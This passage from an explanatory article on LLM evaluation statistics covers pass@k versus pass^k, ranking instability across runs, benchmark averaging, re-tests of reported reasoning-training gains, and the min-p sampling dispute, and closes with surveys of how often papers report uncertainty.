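Putting the observed success rate of 0.6 straight into the definitions gives biased estimates: 0.84 for pass@k and 0.36 for pass^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) notes that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu show that it overestimates pass^k, because it can count the same successful attempt twice.

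A worse mistake is to apply the definitions to the average score of the whole benchmark. This gives both C and D a pass^5 of 3.1%, which is right for D but far too low for C.

### How far apart are the two measures in practice?

In the repeated SWE-bench Verified runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5), so about 37% of tasks had mixed results. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent consistently solves or consistently fails many of the tasks.

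Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. With R2E-Gym at temperature 0, however, Devstral-2 averaged 35.4% and had a pass@5 of about 60%. Its average was one point from DeepSWE-preview's, but their pass@5 scores differed by more than 7 points.

Pass@k suits code because tests can pick out the successful attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent must handle the same request correctly every time.

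Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used both measures on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, with 20 attempts per task. Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by 9 points at one attempt (66.5% against 57.4%) but by 30 points on pass^20 (47.5% against 17.6%), so the average greatly understated the difference in consistency.

Pass^20 is a severe test because an agent with a 97% chance of succeeding at a task succeeds 20 times in a row only 54% of the time. Another LLM played the customer and varied its wording between attempts, so awkwardly phrased requests may have caused some failures.

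Pass@20, the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts, makes agents look better than they are at this kind of work. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.7%, but its pass@20 was 89.4%. The test software restores the original database before each attempt, whereas an agent that has refunded the wrong order in a real shop can't start again from a clean state.

The two measures can also show what training has changed. Milletarì and Kundu used these business tasks to compare Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training. The average score rose in all five settings, but the differences in pass@5 and pass@20 were not statistically significant. Pass^5 and pass^20 rose more noticeably. They conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. That fits the data, although a model that already solves 89% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts has little room to improve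 on pass@20.

The same averages hide losses on individual tasks. Across the five settings, the trained model's success rate was higher on 291 tasks, lower on 126 and unchanged on 90. Many of the 126 losses are probably due to chance, since a task with a steady 50% success rate would score lower in the second set of 20 attempts about 44% of the time. But 164 tasks changed by more than their 95% intervals, and chance alone would produce roughly 25 such changes. Milletarì and Kundu don't separate gains from losses in that count, so the number of real losses is unclear.

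### Do rankings change between runs?

When two methods have similar averages, their ranking can change from run to run. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues compared each single-run ranking of their eight models with the ranking based on all three runs. In 10 of 12 comparisons, at least one pair of models was in a different order. The 12 comparisons seem to come from three runs in each of four conditions (English or Spanish, with one of two prompt styles).

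This result is less alarming than it sounds, because eight models form 28 pairs and one reversed pair is enough for a case to count. If only three pairs were nearly tied, each with a 40% chance of reversing, 78% of single-run rankings would contain a reversal. Comparisons of the other models with the leader, Grok-4, gave the same verdicts on statistical significance with one run as with three.

*ReasonBENCH* measures how often one system beats another. It tests 10 reasoning strategies on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and then tests 12 models with a plain prompt. It runs each combination 30 times on each of six tasks, which range from arithmetic puzzles and coding to writing sonnets.

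The distributions of run scores overlapped a lot. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the best strategy shown, ReAct, beat its nearest rival, FoA, in 77% of head-to-head runs. The best model, o4-mini, beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88%. If scores are bell-shaped, 77% corresponds to a gap of about one run-to-run standard deviation. With thirty runs of each strategy, a gap of that size is about four standard errors from zero, so ReAct's lead on these questions is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a comparison based on one run of each strategy would still miss that lead about a quarter of the time.

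Some scoring systems make the swings much larger. Developers often report a model's Elo rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

$$P(\text{i beats j})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

*When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested five models three times on the same eight contests. It placed each model among the human contestants and calculated the rating that would predict its rank. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1,832 in the first run, 1,503 in the second and 1,483 in the third. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 349-point advantage, the gap between the first and third runs, should win 88% of the time.

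DeepSeek v3.1 rose from 1,365 in its first run to 1,580 in its third. MiniMax-M2 was 467 points ahead of it in the first run and 97 points behind in the third. Kimi K2 stayed between 1,919 and 1,948, ahead of both throughout.

The ratings vary so much because they depend on few problems. Contests in the full collection average seven problems each, and in the hardest division, solving a single problem can rank a model above a large share of the contestants. DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in such a contest in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1,348 points. That difference alone changes an average over eight contests by 169 points.

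### Why can close pairs swap while the ranking barely moves?

Buran and Čadek report a correlation of 0.995 or higher between their agent rankings. This figure appears to compare rankings from different statistical models of the same results. If so, it doesn't measure how much rerunning the agents would change a ranking. Even with a correlation that high between two runs, many pairs of agents could still switch order.

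The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s two ranks and there are $N$ agents without ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i\delta_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

When two neighbours swap places, each moves by one rank, which adds only 2 to the sum of squared rank differences. If first swapped with second, third with fourth and so on through a ranking of 50 agents, the rank correlation would still be 0.998. In a ranking of eight, a single swap lowers it from 1 to 0.976.

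Neighbours in the ranking are also the agents most likely to swap places. If run scores have an SD of 1.5 points, two agents whose true scores are 1 point apart will finish in the wrong order in about 32% of single-run comparisons, while agents 10 points apart will almost never do so. A leaderboard can therefore reliably separate strong agents from weak ones and still be a poor guide to which of two neighbours is better. A small reported gain over the previous best method is a claim about neighbours, so a high correlation for the whole ranking does little to support it.

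### Averaging over several benchmarks

Many papers report one average over several benchmarks, usually giving each the same weight. In this invented example, a researcher runs an old and a new method once on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items | Old method | New method | Gain in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 30 | 40.0% (12 right) | 53.3% (16) | +13.3 | 9.1 |
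| Coding | 500 | 70.0% (350) | 69.0% (345) | −1.0 | 2.1 |
| General knowledge | 1,000 | 80.0% (800) | 78.0% (780) | −2.0 | 1.3 |
| Equal-weight average | | 63.3% | 66.8% | +3.4 | 3.1 |

The standard errors use Wang's approximation for a paired gap with one run per model, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the average gain, the squared standard errors add, and dividing by the number of benchmarks gives

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{3}\sqrt{9.1^2+2.1^2+1.3^2}=3.1.$$

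The new method's average score is 3.4 points higher, although it answers 21 fewer questions correctly. It solves four more mathematics problems and gets 25 fewer answers right elsewhere, but each mathematics problem moves the average by 1.1 points and each knowledge question by only 0.03. The mathematics benchmark also accounts for 93% of the variance of the average. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 9.6 points, so we can't tell from these data whether the new method is better or worse on average.

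Weighting every item equally turns the gain into a loss of 1.4 points, with a standard error of 1.1. This weighting is not necessarily fairer, because general knowledge gets nearly two thirds of the weight just for having more questions. The weights should reflect what the method is for. A researcher who chooses them after seeing the results can often determine which method wins.

Running the small benchmark more often reduces the noise in the average under any weighting. If nearly all the noise in the mathematics gap comes from run-to-run variation, ten runs of each method would cut the standard error of that gap from 9.1 to 2.9 points and the standard error of the equal-weight average from 3.1 to 1.3. But readers would still see the losses on the other two benchmarks only if the paper reported each result separately.

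Real averages hide similar differences. On the business tasks tested by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4%, a difference well within the noise. On travel bookings, GPT-5.4 led by 68% to 50%, a gap of more than three standard errors even without pairing. Claude Opus 5 made up for this with smaller leads in the other four settings. A travel company that relied on the average would probably choose the wrong model. In *ReasonBENCH*, FoA has the highest average over the six tasks, 0.45 against ReAct's 0.30, but ReAct usually beat it on HotpotQA.

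The average score on a single benchmark can also hide differences between subjects. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that model rankings vary substantially across the subjects of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes an experiment that repeatedly built 1,000-item tests from one large pool of questions, using four different mixes of subjects. A model's accuracy typically varied across the mixes by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean. The leaderboard stayed broadly the same, but some pairs of models changed places.

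The number of items in a benchmark only roughly predicts how much noise it will add. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compared scores from successive versions of a model saved during training. Scores on the largest benchmark, which had 33,000 items generated with an LLM's help, fluctuated the most from one version to the next. Averaging over so many items didn't remove the fluctuations, probably because each training update changed the answers to many similar questions at once.

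## How often do reported gains survive repetition?

Some published gains almost vanish when another team measures them, while others persist. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested eight models trained with reinforcement learning to improve at mathematics, and judged only one clearly better across benchmarks. In the same study, all six models trained on worked solutions kept large gains.

### Four ways for a gain to vanish

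More runs can only correct for run noise, so they do not help if the baseline's score is systematically too low. Suppose the software that reads the answers missed four of method A's correct answers in every run of the invented data set. A's real average would be 75, one point above B's. Every repetition with the same software would still give about 71, and B's false lead would look more and more certain.

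Unequal tuning has a similar effect. A team may try dozens of settings for its own method but run the old one only with its default settings. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) mention a new optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training) that seemed to beat the standard one. Another researcher then found that the new optimizer's developers had tuned the standard one badly, so repeating their experiment would have produced the same winner.

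A method can also overfit to one benchmark if its training data or settings happen to suit that benchmark's questions. Its lead is then repeatable on that benchmark but shrinks or disappears on others.

### Nine models trained from the same starting point

Developers of reasoning models measured their gains in different ways. For AIME'24, Hochlehnert and colleagues list seven evaluation packages plus several teams' own code, temperatures from 0 to 0.7, answer limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and from 1 to 64 attempts per problem. In their own tests, changing only the temperature moved a model's average by up to 15 points.

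They therefore ran all the models with the same software package on identical rented machines. They tuned the sampling settings separately for each model, including the baselines, and used each model's own prompt format. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or 4,096 for models built on Qwen2.5-Math. They used ten seeds on AIME'24, AIME'25 and AMC'23, and three on MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. This setup deals with run noise and, as far as possible, with badly measured baselines and unequal tuning. Results on the newer AIME'25 problems give some indication of overfitting.

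Nine of the models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that had learned from a much larger model's solutions. Their developers then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. Two of the nine, L1-Exact and L1-Max, were trained mainly to give shorter answers and were no more accurate than the starting model. The table shows the gains of the other seven in percentage points. The number in brackets is the gain divided by its standard error, calculated from the published SDs. With ten runs per model, a ratio above 2.1 is significant at the 5% level.

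| Model | AIME'24 (start: 28.7%) | AIME'25 (start: 22.3%) | AMC'23 (start: 71.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 (0.1) | −1.0 (−0.5) | +3.5 (2.2) |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 (0.9) | +0.4 (0.2) | +1.5 (0.7) |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 (0.5) | +2.4 (0.9) | −2.3 (−1.1) |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 (2.6) | +1.7 (0.7) | +1.0 (0.5) |
| II-Thought | +3.3 (1.4) | +1.7 (0.8) | +8.0 (3.9) |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 (3.7) | +4.7 (2.3) | +7.3 (4.1) |
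| DeepScaleR | +8.3 (3.2) | +8.0 (3.7) | +4.7 (2.5) |

The Open-RS models were reported to gain 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench. In the re-test, the 95% intervals for the gains of all three models stay below 10 points on these benchmarks. For example, the interval for Open-RS2 on AIME'24 runs from about −3 to 9 points. The re-test therefore contradicts the reported gains but does not rule out smaller ones.

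Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that Open-RS and STILL-3 brought no significant improvement, II-Thought and FastCuRL brought modest gains, and only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. The table supports most of these conclusions. STILL-3 and Open-RS1 each have one significant result, but one or two significant results in 21 comparisons could easily occur by chance.

The evidence for separating DeepScaleR from FastCuRL is much weaker. Averaged over the three benchmarks in the table, DeepScaleR gained 7.0 points and FastCuRL 6.5. FastCuRL scored slightly higher on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. DeepScaleR's lead on AIME'25 is 3.3 points, or 1.8 standard errors.

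The same paper draws a harsher conclusion in a figure caption, which states that all the improvements on AIME'24 fall within the range of the starting model's own runs, suggesting that none of the methods significantly outperforms it. But that range shows how much single runs vary, while each method's score is an average of ten runs. DeepScaleR's gain is 1.7 times the SD of the starting model's runs but 3.2 times the gain's own standard error.

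Light-R1, an eighth accuracy-focused model, started from the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model. It gained 0.7 points on AIME'24 and 2.0 on AIME'25 and lost 1.5 on AMC'23, all well within the noise.

### Gains from weaker starting points

Reinforcement learning did better when it started from base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. All seven models trained this way had higher averages than their base models on MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. On MATH500, six gained between 12 and 22 points. The seventh, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of SimpleRL-Zoo, rose from 3.3% to 12.0%, but its three runs varied too much for that gain to be significant.

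A base model is a weak baseline, however. Qwen's developers had already released instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which are trained to follow requests, and these usually did as well or better. Hochlehnert and colleagues name Open Reasoner Zero as the one exception and say it beat the instruction-tuned model on every benchmark, but their results table shows it ahead by 7 to 9 points on five of the six and behind by 3 on Minerva.

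Some gains by methods trained from base models did not carry over to newer problems. LIMR, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 and lost 0.9 on AIME'25. Oat-Zero, trained from the same model, gained 7.3 and 0.1 points. Run-to-run noise is too small to explain these differences, and Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute them to overfitting. But each exam has only 30 problems, so the 2024 exam may have contained more problems that suited these methods. Hochlehnert and colleagues see the same pattern in FastCuRL, but the evidence there is much weaker because its gain fell only from 7.6 to 4.7 points, a difference of about one standard error.

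Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, gave the most dependable gains. The six models in this group all beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME'24, AIME'25 and AMC'23, each time by at least 3.4 standard errors. Counting the other benchmarks, 32 of 33 averages were higher. The smallest gain on AIME'24 was 5.5 points and the largest 40.7. (The grouping is not entirely clean, since the developers of one of the six, Eurus2 Prime, also used reinforcement learning.)

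This does not mean supervised fine-tuning is better in general. These models started at 12.3% on AIME'24, and several were trained on solutions written by the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. The reinforcement learning methods with the poorest results started from models that had already had that kind of training and so had already made the easiest improvements.

OpenThinker2, a supervised model, scored 53.0% on AIME'24, against 30.5% for its predecessor, OpenThinker, and also did much better on AIME'25 and AMC'23. It did worse than OpenThinker on three benchmarks missing from its developers' announcement, including MATH500, where the score fell from 88.3% to 81.6%, and OlympiadBench, where it fell from 55.6% to 46.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that the developers chose training data that suited the benchmarks they reported. A formatting or answer-extraction problem might also explain the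 results, because MATH500 is much easier than AIME and the model improved on the harder problems while failing more of the easier ones.

Gains that survive repetition can also differ in kind. On AIME'24, DeepScaleR improved on its starting model by 9.0 points in pass@1 but by only 0.2 in pass@10. It seems to have become more reliable on problems that the starting model could already solve occasionally. The supervised model s1.1 gained 5.7 points in pass@1 and 13.5 in pass@10, so it solved problems that its starting model rarely or never solved. On AIME'25, DeepScaleR's gain shrank less, from 4.4 points in pass@1 to about half that in pass@10.

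### Baselines that papers scored too low

Several widely shared papers in 2025 reported that models improved at mathematics after reinforcement learning with little or no useful feedback. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including one that trained on a single example and three that rewarded models for their own confidence. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the score reported by the model's developers or by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported a score for the untrained model that was low enough to make the size of the improvement unclear. In several, the trained model scored below the untrained model's correctly measured score.

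One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that even random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH500, from a starting score of about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model, and the developers of two other training methods got similar figures. The right-hand column below shows what remains of each gain if the starting score is 64.3% and the final score stays as reported.

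| What the training rewarded | Reported gain | Gain over a 64.3% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 21.4 points | about 6 |
| Correct formatting | 16.4 | 1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 9 |
| Correct answers, with one training problem | 24.4 | 9 |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 | 11 |
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13–14 |

On this reading, a better prompt or better answer extraction would have produced about 15 points of every gain without training. The reward for correct formatting fits this explanation particularly well, because almost all of its gain disappears.

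The calculation mixes scores from two evaluation setups, though. If the better setup would also have raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, the reported gains would be correct. The auditors could not check this by running the untrained and trained models through the same setup, because the teams had not released their trained models. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and the models' individual answers.

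The correct baseline is also unclear. Qwen's developers reported 55.4% for the same base model on the full MATH test set, from which MATH500's 500 problems are drawn. Randomly choosing 500 problems would rarely produce a 9-point gap, so differences in the prompt and grading probably account for much of it. The audit also relies heavily on measurements by Hochlehnert and colleagues, and Prabhu is an author of both studies. The audit gives good reason to distrust the size of the reported gains, but it does not show that they are zero.

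Chandak and colleagues' main argument holds despite these objections. If better prompts and settings can raise a model's score as much as training does, a higher score after training isn't evidence of better reasoning.

### The dispute over min-p sampling

A long argument over a method called min-p shows how two teams can look at much the same data and disagree about whether a gain exists. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p as a way to get varied but coherent text at high temperatures. It removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability:

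$$\text{keep token } v \text{ if } p_v \ge p_{\text{base}}\times p_{\max}.$$

In one of their examples, a model at temperature 3 completes a sentence about rainbows and the dispersion of light. It gives "light" a probability of 34.4%, "sunlight" 8.1% and "water" 3.4%. With $p_{\text{base}}=0.1$, the cut-off is 3.44%, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain. The older top-p method adds tokens from most to least likely until their probabilities reach a fixed total, often 90%, so it also keeps "water" and many stranger words.

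The min-p paper received an oral presentation at ICLR 2025. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then reviewed its evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that min-p improves neither quality nor diversity.

Much of the disagreement is about what to hold constant. Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods at the same temperature, which they say reflects how people use them. These are their scores for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

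| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

Min-p is far better at temperature 1.5, but 0.7 is the better setting for getting correct answers, and there top-p is slightly ahead. Top-p also leads for Mistral Large on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a best score of 40.2% against 38.2% for min-p. Mistral 7B's best GPQA scores are almost identical, at 29.0% and 29.2%.

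Min-p's most striking result on GPQA is a score about equal to random guessing. At temperature 3, Mistral 7B scored 24.6% with min-p and 0.5% with top-p, while guessing among the four options would score 25%. Min-p kept the model producing valid answers, but there is no evidence that it preserved the model's knowledge of science.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked which sampling method scores best when each gets the same amount of tuning. They ran 18 models on GSM8K with four methods, 31 temperatures, six values of each method's own setting (where it has one), and three seeds, using about 6,000 GPU-hours. They drew the same number of configurations at random for each method, kept the best score, and repeated this 150 times. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the method made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p was best for the other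 three.

Nguyen and colleagues objected that this test used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. The critics had copied the format from Nguyen and colleagues' example code, but they repeated the sweep with the standard format. The results were nearly the same, except that min-p was now ahead for two Gemma 2 models. Equal tuning thus removed most of min-p's advantage in accuracy, at least on this benchmark and for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

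The two teams also disagree about a study in which 54 people rated stories for quality and diversity. Nguyen and colleagues originally reported that min-p scored higher than top-p in all settings, based on a single test that pooled all the ratings. In half of the settings, top-p used a threshold of 0.1, which leaves the model almost no choice of words. Readers gave those stories diversity scores of about 2 out of 10, against 6 to 8 for min-p, so this badly chosen threshold contributed much of the pooled difference. The paper also left out the ratings for plain sampling, which uses only a temperature, and Nguyen and colleagues added them after the critics pointed this out.

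For the remaining settings, Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with two methods on two ratings at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five tests, but in only one after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests to limit false positives. In that test, min-p was rated higher in quality than plain sampling at temperature 3.

That result refutes the claim of consistent superiority, but it is not good evidence that min-p makes no difference. All 12 differences favoured min-p, by an average of 0.3 points on the 10-point scale. Five were significant, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. The 12 tests are far from independent because they share the same readers and stories, but these ratings still make a small advantage more plausible than none.

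Both teams' tests also treat readers as the source of variation, although every reader rated the same three stories per setting. Even with fifty readers, the tests can show only that people preferred those particular stories, not that min-p would produce better ones next time. This is the same mistake as using run noise alone to judge a result on new items.

Nguyen and colleagues have kept their main conclusions. A later version of their paper cites outside tests that found similar benefits at medium and high temperatures. It also reports a second reader study, with longer stories and different settings, which they say reinforces the first. Schaeffer and colleagues found in the same data that min-p led only in conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere. One of the original experiments did give min-p and top-p 20 settings each, and min-p offered the better trade-off between accuracy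 and variety of correct answers. The critics' GSM8K sweep measured only accuracy, so it doesn't contradict that finding.

The evidence fits a narrower claim than either side makes. Min-p limits how much high temperatures degrade a model's output, which may matter to someone who wants unusual text, but nobody has shown that it raises the best accuracy a model can reach.

Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, reports that conferences rejected the critics' work several times. That account gives only one side, but it describes a second case with the same pattern. P-less sampling, also presented as an ICLR oral, has no settings to tune and beat rivals that ran with default settings. When its own developers ran a wider search, tuned top-p came within 0.003 of it (0.264 against 0.267) on a measure of accuracy across temperatures. A method that needs no tuning may still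 be useful, but that is a different advantage from higher accuracy.

### Gains that held when the developers retrained

Some developers now repeat their own training runs. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Their method gives the model the outcomes of a group of its own attempts, has it identify which searches were worth making, and trains it to make those searches without that information. They trained models with SD-Search and two rival methods, using five seeds for each, and tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks.

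| Method | Average score | SD over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRefine | 40.4% | 0.8 points |
| SD-Search | 42.8% | 0.8 |
| Thinker | 42.9% | 0.7 |

SD-Search had a higher average score than AutoRefine on every seed. The 2.4-point gap has a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 3.6 points, so lucky training runs are very unlikely to explain it. A badly measured baseline is also an unlikely explanation, because the retrained AutoRefine scored within 0.1 points of the 40.5% that Ma and colleagues list from earlier work.

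SD-Search and Thinker are level on average, as Ma and colleagues claim. Thinker depends on training data from a model with 72 billion parameters, so matching it without that data is a useful result. But SD-Search leads by about 3 points on two benchmarks of simple factual questions, while Thinker leads by 4.6 points on 2Wiki, which requires combining several facts.

The repeated training runs did not include MR-Search, the closest rival of the same type. Its published average is 41.4%, 1.4 points below SD-Search. If that figure comes from one training run with the same spread as the others, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors. The claim that SD-Search beats every method of its type is therefore less well supported than the claim that it beats AutoRefine.

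In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) present EAPO, which changes how reinforcement learning assigns credit within an answer. EAPO gives extra reward to words the model was unsure about when the answer is correct, and extra penalties to words it was confident about when the answer is wrong. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base three times with EAPO and three times with each of five other methods. The table compares EAPO with the best of the five, RLRT, using averages over 32 attempts per problem.

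| Benchmark | RLRT | EAPO | Lead in points | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 13.2 ± 0.7 | 20.2 ± 0.7 | 7.0 | 12 |
| AIME'25 | 14.0 ± 1.0 | 17.4 ± 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| AIME'26 | 13.9 ± 0.7 | 16.2 ± 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| HMMT'26 | 7.7 ± 0.7 | 11.4 ± 0.6 | 3.7 | 7.0 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over training runs. Yeo and colleagues note that every lead is larger than the standard deviation of either method. With three runs per method, a lead must be at least 2.8 standard errors to be significant in a t-test. The lead on AIME'26 just misses this threshold, and the other three leads are significant. The average lead over the four benchmarks was 3.8 points in the original experiment and 4.1 points over the three runs.

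EAPO had the highest average pass@32 on all four benchmarks, but none of those leads is significant over three training runs.

The gains are also much smaller on models that already reason well. Yeo and colleagues tested one trained version of Olmo-3-7B-Think three times per benchmark. EAPO led the best competing method by 0.1 to 1.1 points on three benchmarks and trailed by 0.3 on AIME'24. These differences are within the noise of repeated testing, and retraining could add more variation. EAPO's advantage is well supported on a weak base model, but there is little evidence for it on this stronger one.

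In both studies, the team that invented the method also repeated the training. The repetitions account for run-to-run noise, but they cannot rule out that the team put more effort into tuning its own method than the competing methods. A fault in the team's evaluation code would also affect every seed.

### Why these results give no survival rate

The table collects the outcomes that can be counted.

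| Study | What was tested | Gains tested | Gains that held | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on distilled models | 8 models | 1, and 2 more in part | The authors' judgement of significance across benchmarks |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on base models | 7 models | 7 | Higher average than the base model on MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench |
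| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | 6 models | 6 | Significantly above the starting model on AIME'24, AIME'25 and AMC'23 |
| Chandak and colleagues | Reinforcement learning papers | 7 papers | Unclear for most | Comparison with other teams' baseline scores |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Min-p, reader ratings | 12 comparisons | 1 | p < 0.05 after Bonferroni correction |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Min-p, GSM8K | 18 models | 0, or 2 with the standard prompt | Higher best score after equal tuning |
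| Ma and colleagues | SD-Search against AutoRefine | 1 average | 1 | Higher on all five training seeds |
| Yeo and colleagues | EAPO against the best rival | 4 benchmarks | 4 | Lead larger than both SDs over three training runs |

The column totals would be meaningless because the rows count different things and one method accounts for 30 of the tests. The criteria also range from a higher average to significance after a strict correction. Min-p, for example, would have passed all 12 reader comparisons under the criterion used for base models.

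The choice of which methods to re-test also biases any such rate, in both directions. Critics tend to re-test results that already look doubtful. Schaeffer's group turned to min-p after a colleague had spent three months trying to improve on it and found that selective reporting could make any sampling method look best. Developers who repeat their own training have much more reason to publish when the gain holds. Some failed gains never reach the literature. The researcher who found the badly tuned optimizer baseline described it only on Twitter, after concluding that the field would not value a paper about it.

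A gain that is not statistically significant may still be real. With ten runs per model on AIME'24, the test would detect a true gain of 3 points only about a quarter of the time. If all eight reinforcement learning methods had improved their starting models by 3 points, six of the gains would typically not have reached significance.

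## What do researchers report now, and what should they report?

Most LLM papers leave out information that readers need to judge whether a gain would hold, though it would usually fit in one paragraph. In three recent surveys, only about a sixth to a third of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. None of the surveys counted how many runs each comparison used.

### How many papers use statistics?

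*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that each introduced a new language model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, searched the titles and abstracts for language model benchmarks, screened the matches with GPT-4o mini, and had 29 experts read the rest to make the final selection.

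The true figure could be a few points higher or lower, because the expert reviewers sometimes disagreed. They coded 46 of the papers twice, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But that average covers 30 questions, many of which are more open to interpretation than whether a paper contains error bars. The GSM8K paper is an exception to the general pattern, as it compares models over several runs and gives standard deviations.

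People who build a benchmark often test existing models mainly to show that the benchmark works. Those who announce a better method have more reason to check that its lead isn't luck. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) surveys over 2,000 papers released by June 2024 that cite the GPT-3 paper or the GPT-4 technical report. It used GPT-4o to answer a list of questions about each paper. Only a quarter of the papers that claimed state-of-the-art results included statistical tests, a smaller share than among the other papers. The share fell between 2023 and 2024.

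De Wynter checked 100 papers by hand and found that GPT-4o was right about whether they included statistical tests in 89 cases. If it was also wrong about 11% of the papers claiming state-of-the-art results, the true share of those papers with tests could be anywhere from 14% to 36%, depending on whether its mistakes were mostly false alarms or missed tests. Its prompt also listed Pearson correlation as an example of a significance test, so a paper could count as having a test even if its authors never tested whether their method beat the baseline.

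Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, report a similar decline among preprints on text generation. The share that used significance tests, confidence intervals or similar methods fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024. They don't explain how they chose or classified the papers, and they note that some may not have been peer reviewed. The drop would not be statistically significant if the survey covered fewer than about 770 papers in each year. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues cite the drop as a decline in LLM evaluation papers, which is a broader group than the survey covered.

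The surveys are good evidence that most papers contain no statistical test, but much weaker evidence that tests are becoming less common. They also don't show whether the tests were appropriate. For example, an analyst who pools five answers to each question as if they were independent would still count as using statistics in all three surveys.

None of the three recorded how often researchers report effect sizes. De Wynter did ask whether a paper accounted for the randomness of the model's answers, but a yes could mean two runs or fifty. The closest thing to a survey of repetition is an older paper, Bethard's *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022). Bethard read 85 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2021 that mentioned both neural networks and random seeds. In 24 of them, the researchers used one fixed seed, and in another 24 they compared methods by training with several seeds.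 In the other 37, they used seeds for different purposes, such as choosing the best of several trained models. Bethard points out that researchers who never mention a seed probably used only one, so single-seed results were probably more common than these numbers suggest.

### What NeurIPS asks authors to report

NeurIPS has required authors to fill in a checklist when they submit a paper since 2021. The first version had only one question about statistics, whether the paper reported error bars, for example over several random seeds. By 2024, this had grown into a paragraph of guidance. Under that guidance, authors should state whether an error bar is an SD or an SE, how they calculated it, what they assumed and what varied between repetitions, such as the data split, the starting values or the whole run. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that reach impossible values. For example,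 with 98 correct answers out of 100, the usual formula gives a 95% interval that extends to 100.7%.

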